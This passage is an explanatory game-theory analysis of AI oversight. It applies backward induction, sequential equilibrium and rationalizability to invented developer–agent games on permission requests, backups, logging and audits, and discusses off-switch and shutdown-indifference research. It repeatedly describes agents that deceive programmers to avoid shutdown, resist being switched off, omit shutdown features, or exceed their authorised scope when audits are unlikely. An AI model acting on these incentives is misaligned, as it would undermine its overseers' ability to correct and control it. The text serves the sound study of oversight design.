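To see why, suppose two options tie for best at a decision point where every option ends the game. The player who moves there can switch between them by changing its strategy at that point alone. By the condition, the switch changes nobody's payoff, so the procedure carries the same payoffs back whichever option it selects. The shortened game also satisfies the condition, so the same argument applies at each step back to the first move.

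EFR also leaves only one combination of payoffs in such games, by the same argument that shows it leaves a single end point when there are no relevant ties. But Battigalli's proof that these are the backward-induction payoffs covers only games without relevant ties.

Guarino's proof relied on the same condition because it makes the order of removing weakly dominated strategies unimportant. Østerdal also shows that if someone removes only some of the dominated strategies in each of *k* rounds, at most *k* more rounds are needed to reach the same result as removing all of them each time.

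The permission game with the changed number violates the condition. If the agent requests and applies, the developer gets 3 whether or not it monitors, but the agent gets 0 in one case and 4 in the other.

In two kinds of games, whenever one player is indifferent between two endings, the other is too. In the first kind, the players have strictly opposed interests, so any ending that is better for one is worse for the other. Chess, for example, has many ties because it has a vast number of end points but only three results, yet Christian Ewerhart proved that two rounds of removing weakly dominated strategies settle the result of any such game. In the second kind, the players receive identical payoffs. A tie can therefore cause trouble between a developer and an agent only if their interests partly overlap, which is the usual assumption in oversight.

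A game can violate the condition and still have the same payoffs in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (2023) contains a small game in which the first player either chooses between payoffs of 0 and 2 for itself or lets the second player choose for it. The second player gets 0 in every case. The paper lists three subgame-perfect equilibria, all with payoffs (2,0), because the first player can secure 2 without relying on the second player. The same would hold in the permission game if routine review were worth more than 4 to the agent. The agent would then submit its work however the developer broke the tie.

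### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a tie matters even though both players have the same payoffs. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, and only the human knows *U*. If the robot acts at once, both players get *U*, and if it switches itself off, both get 0. If it waits, the human either allows the action, for *U*, or switches the robot off, for 0.

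A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting is worth the average of *U* and 0, whichever is larger. Without waiting, the robot can only choose the option that looks better on average. Its gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the expected value given the robot's beliefs. Suppose *U* is 10 or −6 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting gives 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, or 5 on average, so the gain from deferring is 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative with a rational human, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks that *U* might be positive and might be negative.

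If the robot is certain that *U* is 10, waiting and acting both lead to 10, so the gain is zero and the robot is indifferent. The human also gets 10 either way, so the game still satisfies Marx and Swinkels's condition, and the tie harms neither player in the model. But if the human might press the switch by mistake with probability *e* above zero, however small, waiting is worth only 10(1 − *e*), and the robot strictly prefers to act.

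The robot's uncertainty protects the human's control against such mistakes to an extent we can calculate. Let *c* be the robot's confidence that the action is good (*U* = 10) rather than bad (*U* = −6), and let *e* be the probability that the human decides wrongly in either case. Compared with acting at once, waiting saves 6 if the human stops a bad action and loses 10 if the human stops a good one. The robot waits if 6(1 − *c*)(1 − *e*) is larger than 10*ce*.

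| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Gain from deferring to a human who makes no mistakes | Error rate up to which the robot still defers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 6.25% |
| 99% | 0.06 | about 0.6% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which the human is most likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

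σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction),

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ measures how strongly that probability rises with *U*, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. Their example of a negative result is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's use of an off switch would reveal almost nothing about *U*, so the car should not offer one.

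A designer could respond by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. This strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but makes its choices worse. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot generated the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

Another, more basic objection to relying on uncertainty is that an agent's uncertainty may not extend to a mistake in its design. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical agent designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing their displeasure. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and be eager to learn, but it would still resist being switched off to stop the drugging. In terms of the off-switch game, the agent has become confident that *U* is positive and treats the human's attempt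 to stop it as an error.

### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

Soares and colleagues examine a different approach, in which the designers create a tie on purpose. Thornley describes the *shutdown problem* as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The second requirement suggests an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) starts with an AI kept next to explosives in case it turns against people. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator, and indifference is supposed to remove that reason.

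A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't reliably make the agent indifferent. If the reward is too low, the agent gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting them to press it, possibly by doing something alarming. Even a reward that is exactly right at the start becomes wrong when the agent's prospects change, for instance if it wins a lottery.

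Soares and colleagues therefore study a reward that adjusts itself. In their model, the agent takes an action *a*, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent's payoff comes from its normal goals, U_N. If somebody does, it comes from a function that rewards shutting down, U_S, plus a correction *f*(*a*):

*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | no press, *a*] − E[U_S | press, *a*].

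The correction replaces the payoff the agent expects from shutting down with the payoff it would have expected from carrying on. The agent's expected payoff is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, whatever *a* is.

Suppose, for example, that normal work is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 1, and the programmers will press the button with probability 1/2. The agent can reduce this probability to 1/10 by deceiving them, at a loss of 1 in work.

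| Agent's action | Expected payoff without the correction | Expected payoff with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Act openly | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 | 10 |
| Deceive the programmers | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 | 9 |

With the correction, the agent no longer deceives. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any utility, however little, to change the probability that somebody presses the button. Once somebody does, the agent also shuts down as intended, because the correction is the same whatever it does at that stage.

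But if deception doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, the corrected agent gets 10 whether or not it deceives, so it is indifferent, although the programmers are not. Marx and Swinkels's condition excludes this kind of tie, and backward induction allows both actions.

An indifferent agent will make the wrong choice for any small advantage. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up its ability to shut down for even the smallest gain in normal work, however large the loss according to U_S. In their example, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey a shutdown command takes slightly longer, the agent leaves that feature out. The correction compensates the agent in advance for a failed shutdown, so it has no reason to prevent one.

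The correction also distorts how the agent treats chance, because it makes the agent act as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 under the agent's normal goals if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, heads is the only result that can occur without a press. Since the agent assumes no press, it expects 10 and builds the arm, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

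Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve this second problem. They consider the loss of shutdown ability harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it also produces the indifference. They say that another version of the method, by Armstrong, avoids that loss, but that agents using it still act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose avoiding indifference by building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers could then use shutdown as a reward for useful work. The danger, as when the reward for shutdown is set too high, is that the agent may manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem. In a game tree, the agent would strictly prefer shutting down to carrying on, but the developer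 would have to make sure that useful work is an easier route to shutdown than causing alarm.

### Small payments

The simplest way to break a tie is to make one option slightly better. In the ultimatum game, a proposer does this by keeping 99 units instead of 100.

In the permission game, the developer could attach a small bonus to monitored deployment, such as extra budget for the team that carries it out. If this raises the value of monitoring from 3 to 3.01, backward induction and EFR both predict routine review again. The developer gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get from unmonitored deployment, and it never pays the bonus, because no deployment takes place.

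A bonus of 0.01 for not monitoring has the opposite effect, and the agent may be able to supply it. If the agent's work is slightly more convenient to use without monitoring, the developer prefers not to monitor, and the agent makes the request. A bonus for monitoring also has to exceed any error in the estimate of the developer's payoffs. If monitoring lowers the developer's payoff by an unnoticed 0.05, a bonus of 0.01 doesn't change the developer's choice.

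For the same reason, an analyst cannot simply remove ties by adjusting the payoffs a little. *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* (Megiddo, 2023) points out that an adjustment that hardly matters to the indifferent player may matter greatly to the others, and their change in behaviour can then have a large effect on the indifferent player. In the permission game, the sign of an arbitrarily small adjustment determines whether the developer gets about 3 or gets 4.

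A designer could add a small penalty for tampering with the shutdown button, which would break the tie in the deception example. Soares and colleagues consider such penalties unsatisfactory for agents that already have some reason to tamper, because the penalty gives them a reason to look for ways of tampering that its definition doesn't cover.

### Rules for resolving ties

A developer could also leave the payoffs unchanged and announce that it will monitor every deployment when it is indifferent between monitoring and not monitoring. This announcement is credible, unlike the threat to scrap the agent, because the developer loses nothing by following through. Battigalli makes the same point about his example, where an indifferent player may be able to steer the first player toward the move the indifferent player wants by announcing how it will respond.

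Announcements of this kind can even restore deterrence in the review game. Suppose the developer got 2 after a violation whether it tolerated the violation or rolled back the work. It could then plan to roll back any violation in any of the three rounds. The agent would get 0 from a violation and 1 from compliance, so it would comply throughout, and the developer would receive 13.55 instead of 5.42. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium even though both players know which round is the last.

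The rule works only if the developer is exactly indifferent between rolling back and tolerating. If rolling back is even slightly worse for the developer, it has a reason to break the rule in round 3, and the argument against deterrence again applies to every round back to round 1. The old equilibrium with constant violations also still exists, so the agent must have some reason to believe the announcement.

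In the permission game, the agent prefers routine review whenever it thinks the probability of monitoring is above 1/4. If a coin toss decided monitoring at move 4, making the request would be worth 2 to the agent, less than the 3 it gets from routine review. But this depends on how much the agent values unmonitored deployment. If that were worth 10 instead of 4, the agent would make the request whenever it thought its chance of escaping monitoring was above 3/10, which includes a coin toss.

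### Returning favours

Megiddo proposes to extend backward induction with rules that take account of how the other player has behaved. In his basic game, the first player decides whether the second gets 0 or 1, and the second then decides whether the first gets 0 or 1. Neither choice affects the chooser's own payoff directly, so backward induction allows every outcome.

A choice is *friendly* if, among the options that are best for the player who moves, it is the best for the other player. If the second player is always friendly, the first player gets a payoff of 1 whatever it does, so it has no reason to be friendly. If the second player instead plays *tit-for-tat*, answering friendly choices with friendly ones and unfriendly with unfriendly, the first player gets 1 only by being friendly, in which case the second player also gets 1.

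To build this into backward induction, Megiddo suggests working out a provisional choice at each tie for every relevant attitude toward the other player. With two players, that means one choice if the other has been friendly and another if it has not. The procedure then uses the earlier moves to settle which case applies. In his two-move game, this selects one of the game's existing subgame-perfect equilibria. He supports the method with examples but gives no general theorem about when it produces a single outcome.

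Tit-for-tat doesn't settle whether the developer monitors in the permission game with the tie. If the agent expects no monitoring, a request is its only best choice and therefore counts as friendly. The developer then reciprocates by not monitoring, which confirms the agent's expectation. If the agent expects monitoring, its only best choice is to submit. Megiddo's definition then does not classify a request, so the developer is free to monitor.

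One could instead judge each move by its effect on the developer's payoff. By move 4, the agent has made a request, which ruled out the developer's payoff of 4 from routine review, and has applied for deployment instead of withdrawing, which raised the developer's payoff from 1 to 3. If the request counts, the developer monitors, so the agent submits at the start. If only the latest move counts, the developer deploys without monitoring, so the agent makes the request.

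## What happens when moves are simultaneous or hidden?

In the permission game and the review game, each player sees every earlier move before choosing. Real developers often have less information. They may have to answer a request without knowing what the agent did before making it, or decide how closely to monitor a task while the agent is already working on it.

In an invented example, the *backup game*, an agent can submit its work for routine review, or it can ask for access to a live database, with or without first making a backup. The developer sees the request but not whether a backup exists, and then grants or refuses access. Payoffs are again in the order (agent, developer).

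| Agent | Developer would grant access | Developer would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Submit for routine review | (2,2) | (2,2) |
| Make a backup, then request | (3,3) | (1,1) |
| Request without a backup | (1,0) | (0,1) |

Granting is better for the developer if there is a backup, and refusing is better if there isn't. As in the earlier example of a violation that the developer cannot see, backward induction would have to determine the developer's answer before determining the agent's choice, so it has no payoffs to carry back to the agent's move.

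Simultaneous moves create the same difficulty. A game tree can represent them by having one player move first and the other move without seeing that choice, and it doesn't matter which player goes first.

A hidden move doesn't always stop the calculation. If access without a backup were worth 1.5 to the developer instead of 0, granting access would be better whether or not the agent had made a backup. The agent would then make a backup and request access, and play would end at (3,3).

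Subgame-perfect equilibrium doesn't help either. A subgame has to begin at a point that the player moving there can identify, so the backup game has no subgame except itself, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. Suppose the developer could also scrap the agent, which would give both players −5 whether or not there was a backup. An equilibrium in which the agent submits to avoid being scrapped would be subgame perfect, even though scrapping is the developer's worst response in either case.

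### Sequential equilibrium

David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a stronger test in 1982. In their *sequential equilibrium*, a solution consists of the players' strategies together with their beliefs. At each information set, the player who moves there assigns a probability to each point in the set. Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, states the two requirements:

1. From every information set onwards, each player's strategy is optimal given its beliefs there and the other players' strategies.
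2. The beliefs are consistent with the strategies. There must be a sequence of strategies that give every move a positive probability, such that these strategies approach the equilibrium strategies and the beliefs that follow from them by Bayes' rule approach the equilibrium beliefs.

The first requirement eliminates the threat to scrap the agent, because no belief about the backup makes scrapping the best response. The second deals with information sets that play is not supposed to reach. If the agent's strategy is to submit, a request has probability zero, so Bayes' rule cannot determine how likely a backup is after one. Kreps and Wilson solve this by supposing that every player makes errors with a small probability, then letting that probability shrink to zero.

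In the backup game, this allows the developer to hold any belief about whether a request comes with a backup. Suppose the agent makes a request by mistake once in a hundred times, and nine out of ten of these requests come without a backup. If mistaken requests with and without a backup become rarer in the same proportion, the developer still believes that nine out of ten requests lack one. With a different ratio of errors, the developer could believe that nearly all requests have one.

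Let *p* be the probability that a request comes without a backup. Granting is worth 3(1 − *p*) to the developer and refusing is worth 1, so the developer refuses if *p* is above two thirds. The game therefore has two sequential equilibrium outcomes. In one, the agent makes a backup and requests access, and the developer grants it, for (3,3). In the other, the developer would take a request as a sign that there is no backup and refuse it, so the agent submits, and both get a worse payoff, (2,2).

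Milchtaich objects that such beliefs are often arbitrary. A player can justify a strategy by adopting whatever belief makes it optimal, and play never tests that belief. He proposes an *agnostic* sequential equilibrium, in which the strategies must be optimal under every consistent belief. In the backup game, only the equilibrium at (3,3) meets this condition, because refusing would not be optimal if the request came with a backup.

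Some games have no agnostic equilibrium, so the stricter requirement cannot always be met. If routine review were worth 4 to the agent, the agent would submit regardless of what it expected. But no answer the developer could give to a request is best under every belief about the backup, so no complete pair of strategies qualifies. Milchtaich therefore allows solutions that leave some moves open. Here the solution would specify the agent's choice but not the developer's answer, which is enough to determine the outcome.

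The agent's payoffs also rule out the belief behind the refusal. A request without a backup gives the agent at most 1, while routine review gives it 2. Under EFR, the developer therefore concludes that a request comes with a backup and grants the request. The agent expects this and makes the request, so EFR leaves only (3,3).

### When the hidden move takes place

A small change in timing also removes the refusal. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but the agent first makes its request and then decides whether to make a backup while the developer is considering its answer. The part of the game after the request is now a subgame, where making a backup is better for the agent whatever the developer does (3 instead of 1 if the developer grants access, 1 instead of 0 if the developer refuses). The developer therefore expects a backup and grants access, and every sequential equilibrium ends at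 (3,3).

In the original version, a single mistake could explain both the request and the missing backup. With the new timing, a missing backup would be a second mistake, made after the request, and the developer rules this out because it believes the agent will follow its equilibrium strategy from then on. An analyst who is unsure when the agent makes the backup may therefore be unsure of the outcome under sequential equilibrium. Under EFR the timing doesn't matter here, because a request without a backup is a poor plan in both versions.

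### Backward rationalizability

Sequential equilibrium combines backward induction with the assumption that players have correct beliefs about each other's strategies. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* points out that this assumption is hard to justify if people play a game only once, especially if they cannot communicate beforehand. Backward rationalizability drops this assumption. Catonini and Penta (2022), in an early version of *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, trace the concept to Antonio Penta's work in 2010 and Andrés Perea's independent work, published in 2014.

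The concept eliminates strategies in rounds. A strategy survives a round if, at every point in the game, it is optimal given some belief about how the opponent will continue. This belief may give weight only to *continuation plans*, the parts of a strategy that concern the rest of the game, from strategies that survived the previous round. The player must also update its beliefs by Bayes' rule whenever possible.

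A continuation plan may come from a strategy that would never have led to the current point in the game, which EFR does not allow. In the permission game, for example, once the agent has made a request, the developer can expect it to continue like an agent that intended to submit instead and would withdraw from any trial.

Catonini and Penta (2024) stress in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* that the developer may regard an unexpected move as a mistake but doesn't have to. Players in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, by contrast, keep their beliefs about the opponent's strategy however often the opponent departs from it. Catonini and Penta attribute this persistence to the equilibrium assumption rather than to backward reasoning itself.

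They prove three results for finite games that proceed in stages, where players may move simultaneously within a stage but see all earlier moves:

- The order in which one eliminates strategies doesn't affect which ones remain.
- The predictions for the rest of the game after any sequence of moves are the same as if the game had started there.
- One can find the possible behaviour by working backwards. At each of the last stages, one writes down the table of simultaneous choices and repeatedly removes every choice that is not a best response to any remaining belief. One then moves to the stage before, keeping only the continuations that have survived.

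If players never move at the same time and there are no relevant ties, this procedure reduces to ordinary backward induction. Catonini and Penta note that their analysis extends to other finite games in which players remember what they knew and did.

The same idea allows three outcomes in the backup game if the agent decides about the backup before its request. The developer may regard the missing backup as a past mistake, so it may refuse or grant access. The agent may submit because it expects a refusal, or make a backup and request access because it expects approval. If the agent expects approval and the developer refuses, they end at (1,1), which no sequential equilibrium allows. If the agent decides about the backup after its request, the developer must believe that the agent will choose rationally, and only (3,3) remains.

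### Coordinating on oversight

In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, the human and the agent choose simultaneously at every step. The agent either *plays* (acts on its own) or *asks* for oversight, and the human either *trusts* the agent or *oversees* it. Oversight has an effect only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the agent's proposed action goes ahead. Overman and Bayati chose simultaneous moves because a person cannot watch every decision in real time and must decide in advance how much attention to give.

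In their main version, both players receive the same reward. It falls by one amount if an unsafe action goes ahead, by another if the agent asks and by a third if the human oversees. For illustration, suppose these reductions are 10, 1 and 2, and the agent is about to do something unsafe. Each number in the table is the payoff each player receives.

| | Developer trusts | Developer oversees |
|---|---|---|
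| **Agent plays** | −10 | −12 |
| **Agent asks** | −11 | −3 |

The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the developer to oversee, and this is a Nash equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for the agent to play and the developer to trust. If the developer trusts, asking only lowers the payoff by 1, and if the agent plays, overseeing only lowers it by 2. Since each action is a best response to some action by the other player, rationalizability excludes none of the four outcomes. The players could even end up at −12, with the developer overseeing an agent that doesn't ask.

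The agent should ask if it thinks the developer is more than 10% likely to oversee, because asking lowers its payoff by 1 but avoids a loss of 10 if the developer oversees. The developer should oversee if it thinks the agent is more than 20% likely to ask. Because these thresholds are low, moderate confidence in each other is enough to reach the good equilibrium, where the agent asks and the developer oversees. But if the agent asks only 5% of the time and the developer oversees equally rarely, each does better by asking or overseeing even less.

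The difficulty disappears if the developer sees the agent's choice first. If the agent asks, the developer oversees, because −3 is better than −11. If the agent plays, the developer trusts, because −10 is better than −12. The agent therefore compares −3 with −10 and asks. Backward induction leaves only the good outcome, and the same is true if the developer moves first and the agent sees whether the developer is overseeing. An interface that shows the developer each request before the developer has to commit attention would let the developer move second, as long as somebody is available to respond.

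At a safe step, where no violation is possible, the order of moves doesn't matter. Asking lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and overseeing lowers the developer's by 2, whatever the other does, so the agent plays and the developer trusts.

### What Overman and Bayati prove

Their first theorem concerns *Markov potential games*, in which one function tracks both players' incentives. When either player alone changes its policy, that player's expected payoff changes by exactly as much as the function does. The theorem also needs an "ask-burden" assumption, which roughly means that the human gains nothing merely from being asked more questions.

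*Under these two assumptions, if the agent does at least as well by playing instead of asking in some state, the human also does at least as well.*

In the proof, the agent's gain equals the change in the common function, so that change is nonnegative. The human's gain equals the same change plus a term that is nonnegative under the ask-burden assumption, so it is nonnegative too.

The theorem compares two of the agent's choices while the developer's policy stays fixed. In the example, when the developer trusts, both the agent and the developer gain 1 if the agent plays instead of asking. The theorem therefore holds at the bad equilibrium as well. It ensures that the agent's move toward autonomy doesn't hurt the developer under the developer's current policy, but both would be better off with a different pair of policies.

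The second theorem assumes the shared reward and at least one pair of policies that never leads to an unsafe action:

*Among the safe pairs of policies, one with the lowest expected cost of oversight is an equilibrium, provided that players consider only changes that keep the pair safe.*

The final condition matters when the penalty for a violation is small. If it were 1.5 instead of 10 in the example, asking and overseeing would still be the only safe pair of choices, and so would satisfy the theorem. But the developer could raise the payoff from −3 to −2.5 by trusting. The condition rules out this switch because trusting would let the unsafe action go ahead. A large enough penalty makes the safe pair the best one overall, but it doesn't remove the other equilibrium, which is still present in the original example.

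Neither theorem applies directly to the permission game, where the agent's favourite ending is the developer's worst. However, Overman and Bayati have a result for partly shared rewards. If each player's private part is at most κ per step and each step has γ times the weight of the one before, then a move toward autonomy that benefits the agent reduces the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). This bound can be weak. In one of their simulations, the private part reaches 0.5 in size. With γ at 0.99, the value they use to train the base agent, the bound is 200, four times the penalty for a violation.

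### Training two language models to coordinate

In a simulated grid world with patches of lava that the base agent had never learned to avoid, both players learned by trial and error, and violations fell from about 15% to zero. When the players had unequal private costs, the agent ended up asking at about 40% of steps and the simulated human overseeing at about 32%, again without violations.

The main experiment used tasks for AI assistants with access to tools such as email and payment services. Overman and Bayati converted 144 scenarios from the ToolEmu benchmark into small decision problems, 114 for training and 30 for testing. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when the access should end. Language models with about 30 billion parameters played the roles of both the agent and the human overseer. Each learned separately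 from the shared reward, with a penalty of 3 for asking and 3 for overseeing.

| Average over ten runs | Agent asks | Simulated human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps, before training | about 85% | about 85% |
| Risky steps, after training | about 99% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps, before training | 40–50% | 40–50% |
| Safe steps, after training | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The average reward on the test scenarios rose from about −20 to 8.4. The models mainly learned to stop asking and overseeing where there was no risk. This is valuable because people stop giving useful responses if an AI system asks too often, as Overman and Bayati explain in their summary for general readers.

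The experiment provides less evidence about how to escape from the bad equilibrium, because the models already asked and oversaw at 85% of risky steps before training, far above the example's thresholds of 10% and 20%. Their instructions had told the agent to ask when a task was ambiguous or risky, and the overseer to step in when an action could cause harm. Starting with an agent that rarely asked and a person who rarely checked would be a harder test. Overman and Bayati leave experiments with human overseers to future work.

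### An autonomous track

Coordination is harder when the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. In the next invented game, the agent can work in supervised mode, which gives payoffs of (2,2), or enter an autonomous track. On that track, the agent chooses whether to keep a detailed log, and the developer simultaneously chooses light or heavy monitoring.

| On the autonomous track | Light monitoring | Heavy monitoring |
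|---|---|---|
| **Keep a log** | (3,1) | (0,0) |
| **Skip the log** | (0,0) | (1,3) |

One record of the work is enough. The agent prefers to keep its own log, while the developer prefers to rely on its own monitoring. Keeping both records is wasteful, and the work is useless without at least one.

The track by itself has two equilibria without randomisation, one for each kind of record. It also has a mixed equilibrium in which the agent keeps a log with probability 3/4, the developer monitors lightly with probability 1/4, and each expects a payoff of 0.75. The agent enters the track only if it expects more than 2 there, so subgame-perfect equilibrium allows either supervised mode or a log with light monitoring.

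EFR selects one of them in three steps:

1. Entering and skipping the log earns the agent at most 1, less than the 2 it gets in supervised mode, so this plan drops out.
2. If the agent enters, the developer concludes that it will keep a log. Light monitoring is then worth 1 to the developer and heavy monitoring 0, so the developer chooses light monitoring.
3. The agent expects light monitoring and enters, because it will get 3.

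By giving up supervised mode, the agent has in effect announced that it will keep a log, although it hasn't sent any message.

Under backward rationalizability, the developer doesn't have to draw this conclusion. The analysis starts with the track and eliminates nothing there, because every choice is a best response to some belief. At the first move, it eliminates only the plan to enter and skip the log. The developer may still believe that an agent on the track entered by mistake, expects heavy monitoring and will skip the log, and heavy monitoring is the best response to that belief.

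| Solution concept | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Extensive-form rationalizability | Log and light monitoring (3,1) |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Supervised mode (2,2); log and light monitoring (3,1) |
| Backward rationalizability | Supervised mode (2,2); log and light monitoring (3,1); log and heavy monitoring (0,0) |

In the last outcome, the agent enters because it expects light monitoring, and the developer monitors heavily because it expects no log. Both beliefs are defensible but wrong. Catonini and Penta give a similar example in which the first player can take a sure payoff of 4 or enter a simultaneous-move game. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the player stays out because entering would be worth only 2.75. Backward rationalizability also allows entry, since the player might hope for the payoff of 5 that one combination of moves would bring.

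The more convincing prediction depends on how reliably entry indicates logging. The developer should monitor lightly only if it believes the agent is more than 3/4 likely to keep a log. Heavy monitoring is better if more than a quarter of the agents that enter the track skip the log, perhaps because they enter by accident and keep records carelessly. The agent should enter only if it believes light monitoring is more than 2/3 likely.

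Letting one player see the other's move would lead to a single outcome here too, but unlike in the Oversight Game, that outcome depends on who moves first. If the developer can see whether the agent keeps a log before choosing how to monitor, the agent enters and keeps one, for payoffs of (3,1). If the agent sees the level of monitoring first, the developer chooses heavy monitoring. The agent would then get only 1 on the track, so it stays in supervised mode, for payoffs of (2,2). The developer therefore prefers to fix its monitoring policy in advance and make it visible.

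### How the two forms of rationalizability are related

The single EFR outcome of this game is also one of the three that backward rationalizability allows. Meier and Perea prove that this is always so in the dynamic games with imperfect information that they study:

*Every outcome that extensive-form rationalizability allows is also an outcome that backward rationalizability allows.*

The result applies only to outcomes. Strategies can still differ, as the developer's do in the permission game. Catonini and Penta likewise describe backward rationalizability as the weaker concept for outcomes, and add that neither set of strategies has to contain the other.

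If backward rationalizability leaves one outcome, EFR must therefore leave the same one, so an analyst doesn't need to decide how the developer would explain surprising moves. Suppose that a log under heavy monitoring gave the agent 1.5 instead of 0. Keeping a log would then be better for the agent at either level of monitoring. The developer would expect a log and monitor lightly, and the agent would enter the track. Both concepts would predict (3,1). The reverse doesn't hold, because a single EFR outcome may be one of several under backward rationalizability.

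EFR and sequential equilibrium can prescribe different moves. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* describes a game in which a player can take a sure payoff of 3 or enter a stage with simultaneous moves. The second player's only sequential equilibrium response to entry differs from its response under EFR. Researchers have often tried to add forward induction to sequential equilibrium by further restricting the players' beliefs. Such restrictions cannot produce the EFR response in this game, because they can only select among sequential equilibria.

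### Hidden violations and audits

In both coordination games, the players want their choices to match in some way. In this invented *audit game*, the agent either stays within its authorised scope or exceeds it, and the developer decides whether to audit without seeing which it did. The developer wants its choice to match the agent's behaviour, but the agent wants to avoid a match.

| | No audit | Audit |
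|---|---|---|
| **Stay in scope** | (0,0) | (0,−1) |
| **Exceed scope** | (2,−10) | (−6,−3) |

An audit lowers the developer's payoff by 1. An undetected violation lowers it by 10, and an audit reduces that harm to 2. The agent gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 6 if the developer catches it.

No pair of definite choices is stable. If the developer doesn't audit, the agent exceeds its scope. The developer should then audit, so the agent should stay in scope, which makes the audit a waste. For the same reason, rationalizability excludes none of the four choices. An agent may exceed its scope because it expects no audit. Skipping the audit makes sense if the developer expects compliance, and the developer may expect compliance because it thinks the agent expects an audit. This cycle of beliefs can justify every choice. The game has only one stage, so EFR and backward rationalizability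 don't exclude any choices either.

The game does have one Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomise. If the developer audits with probability *a*, a violation is worth 2(1 − *a*) − 6*a* = 2 − 8*a* to the agent. Staying in scope is worth 0, so the agent is indifferent when *a* = 1/4. If the agent exceeds its scope with probability *e*, the developer gets −(1 − *e*) − 3*e* from auditing and −10*e* from not auditing, so it is indifferent when *e* = 1/8. In equilibrium, the agent's expected payoff is 0 and the developer's is −1.25. In about 9% of plays, the agent exceeds its scope and the developer misses it.

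The developer's information set is now reached with positive probability, so the agent's strategy determines the developer's belief that a violation has occurred. That belief is 1/8, and it is not arbitrary like the beliefs in the backup game. But the analysis now relies more on the equilibrium assumption. At an audit rate of 1/4, the agent is indifferent between staying within its scope and exceeding it, so its payoffs give it no reason to exceed its scope exactly one time in eight. Even a developer that knows all the payoffs cannot deduce this number without assuming that both players have correct beliefs.

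Increasing the agent's loss from a detected violation does not reduce violations in equilibrium, because the violation rate depends only on the developer's payoffs. If the agent lost 14 instead of 6, it would still exceed its scope one time in eight. The developer would audit half as often, with probability 1/8, and its expected payoff would still be −1.25. If an audit reduced the developer's payoff by 0.5 instead of 1, however, the violation rate would fall to 1/16 and the developer's expected payoff would rise to −0.625.

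### Committing to an audit rate

The developer can do much better by choosing its audit rate first and letting the agent see it. Suppose it commits to auditing 26% of the agent's tasks at random. The agent's expected payoff from a violation is then 2 − 8 × 0.26 = −0.08, so it stays in scope. The developer's expected payoff is −0.26, because only the audits reduce it. As the audit rate approaches 1/4 from above, this payoff approaches −0.25.

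The agent needs to know the audit rate, but it must not know which tasks the developer will audit. The developer's payoff under different arrangements shows how much this matters.

| What the players see | What happens | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's choice | Audits with probability 1/4, violations with probability 1/8 | −1.25 |
| The agent sees in advance whether the developer will audit | The developer always audits, and the agent stays in scope | −1 |
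| The agent sees only the audit rate | Audits slightly more than 1/4 of the time, no violations | about −0.25 |
| The developer sees the agent's choice before deciding | No violations and no audits | 0 |

Developers usually cannot use the best arrangement, because they audit precisely when they cannot see what the agent did. The next best is a known audit rate with individual audits that the agent cannot predict.

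Commitment also makes backward induction possible again. The developer chooses an audit rate, the agent sees it and responds, and a random draw decides whether there is an audit. If rates must be whole percentages, the developer chooses 25% when an indifferent agent would stay in scope and 26% when it would always exceed its scope. This small difference is like the one between keeping 100 and keeping 99 units in the ultimatum game.

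Once the agent has decided to stay in scope, each audit only lowers the developer's payoff, so the developer has a reason to skip it. An agent that expects this will not believe the announced audit rate, and the game returns to the equilibrium at −1.25. As with the automatic rollback in the review game, the developer needs a mechanism that it cannot override, such as an automated random draw or an outside auditor with a fixed contract. With such a commitment, harsher penalties for the agent do help. If a detected violation carried a penalty of 14, an audit rate just above 1/8 would be enough, and the developer's expected payoff would be about −0.125.

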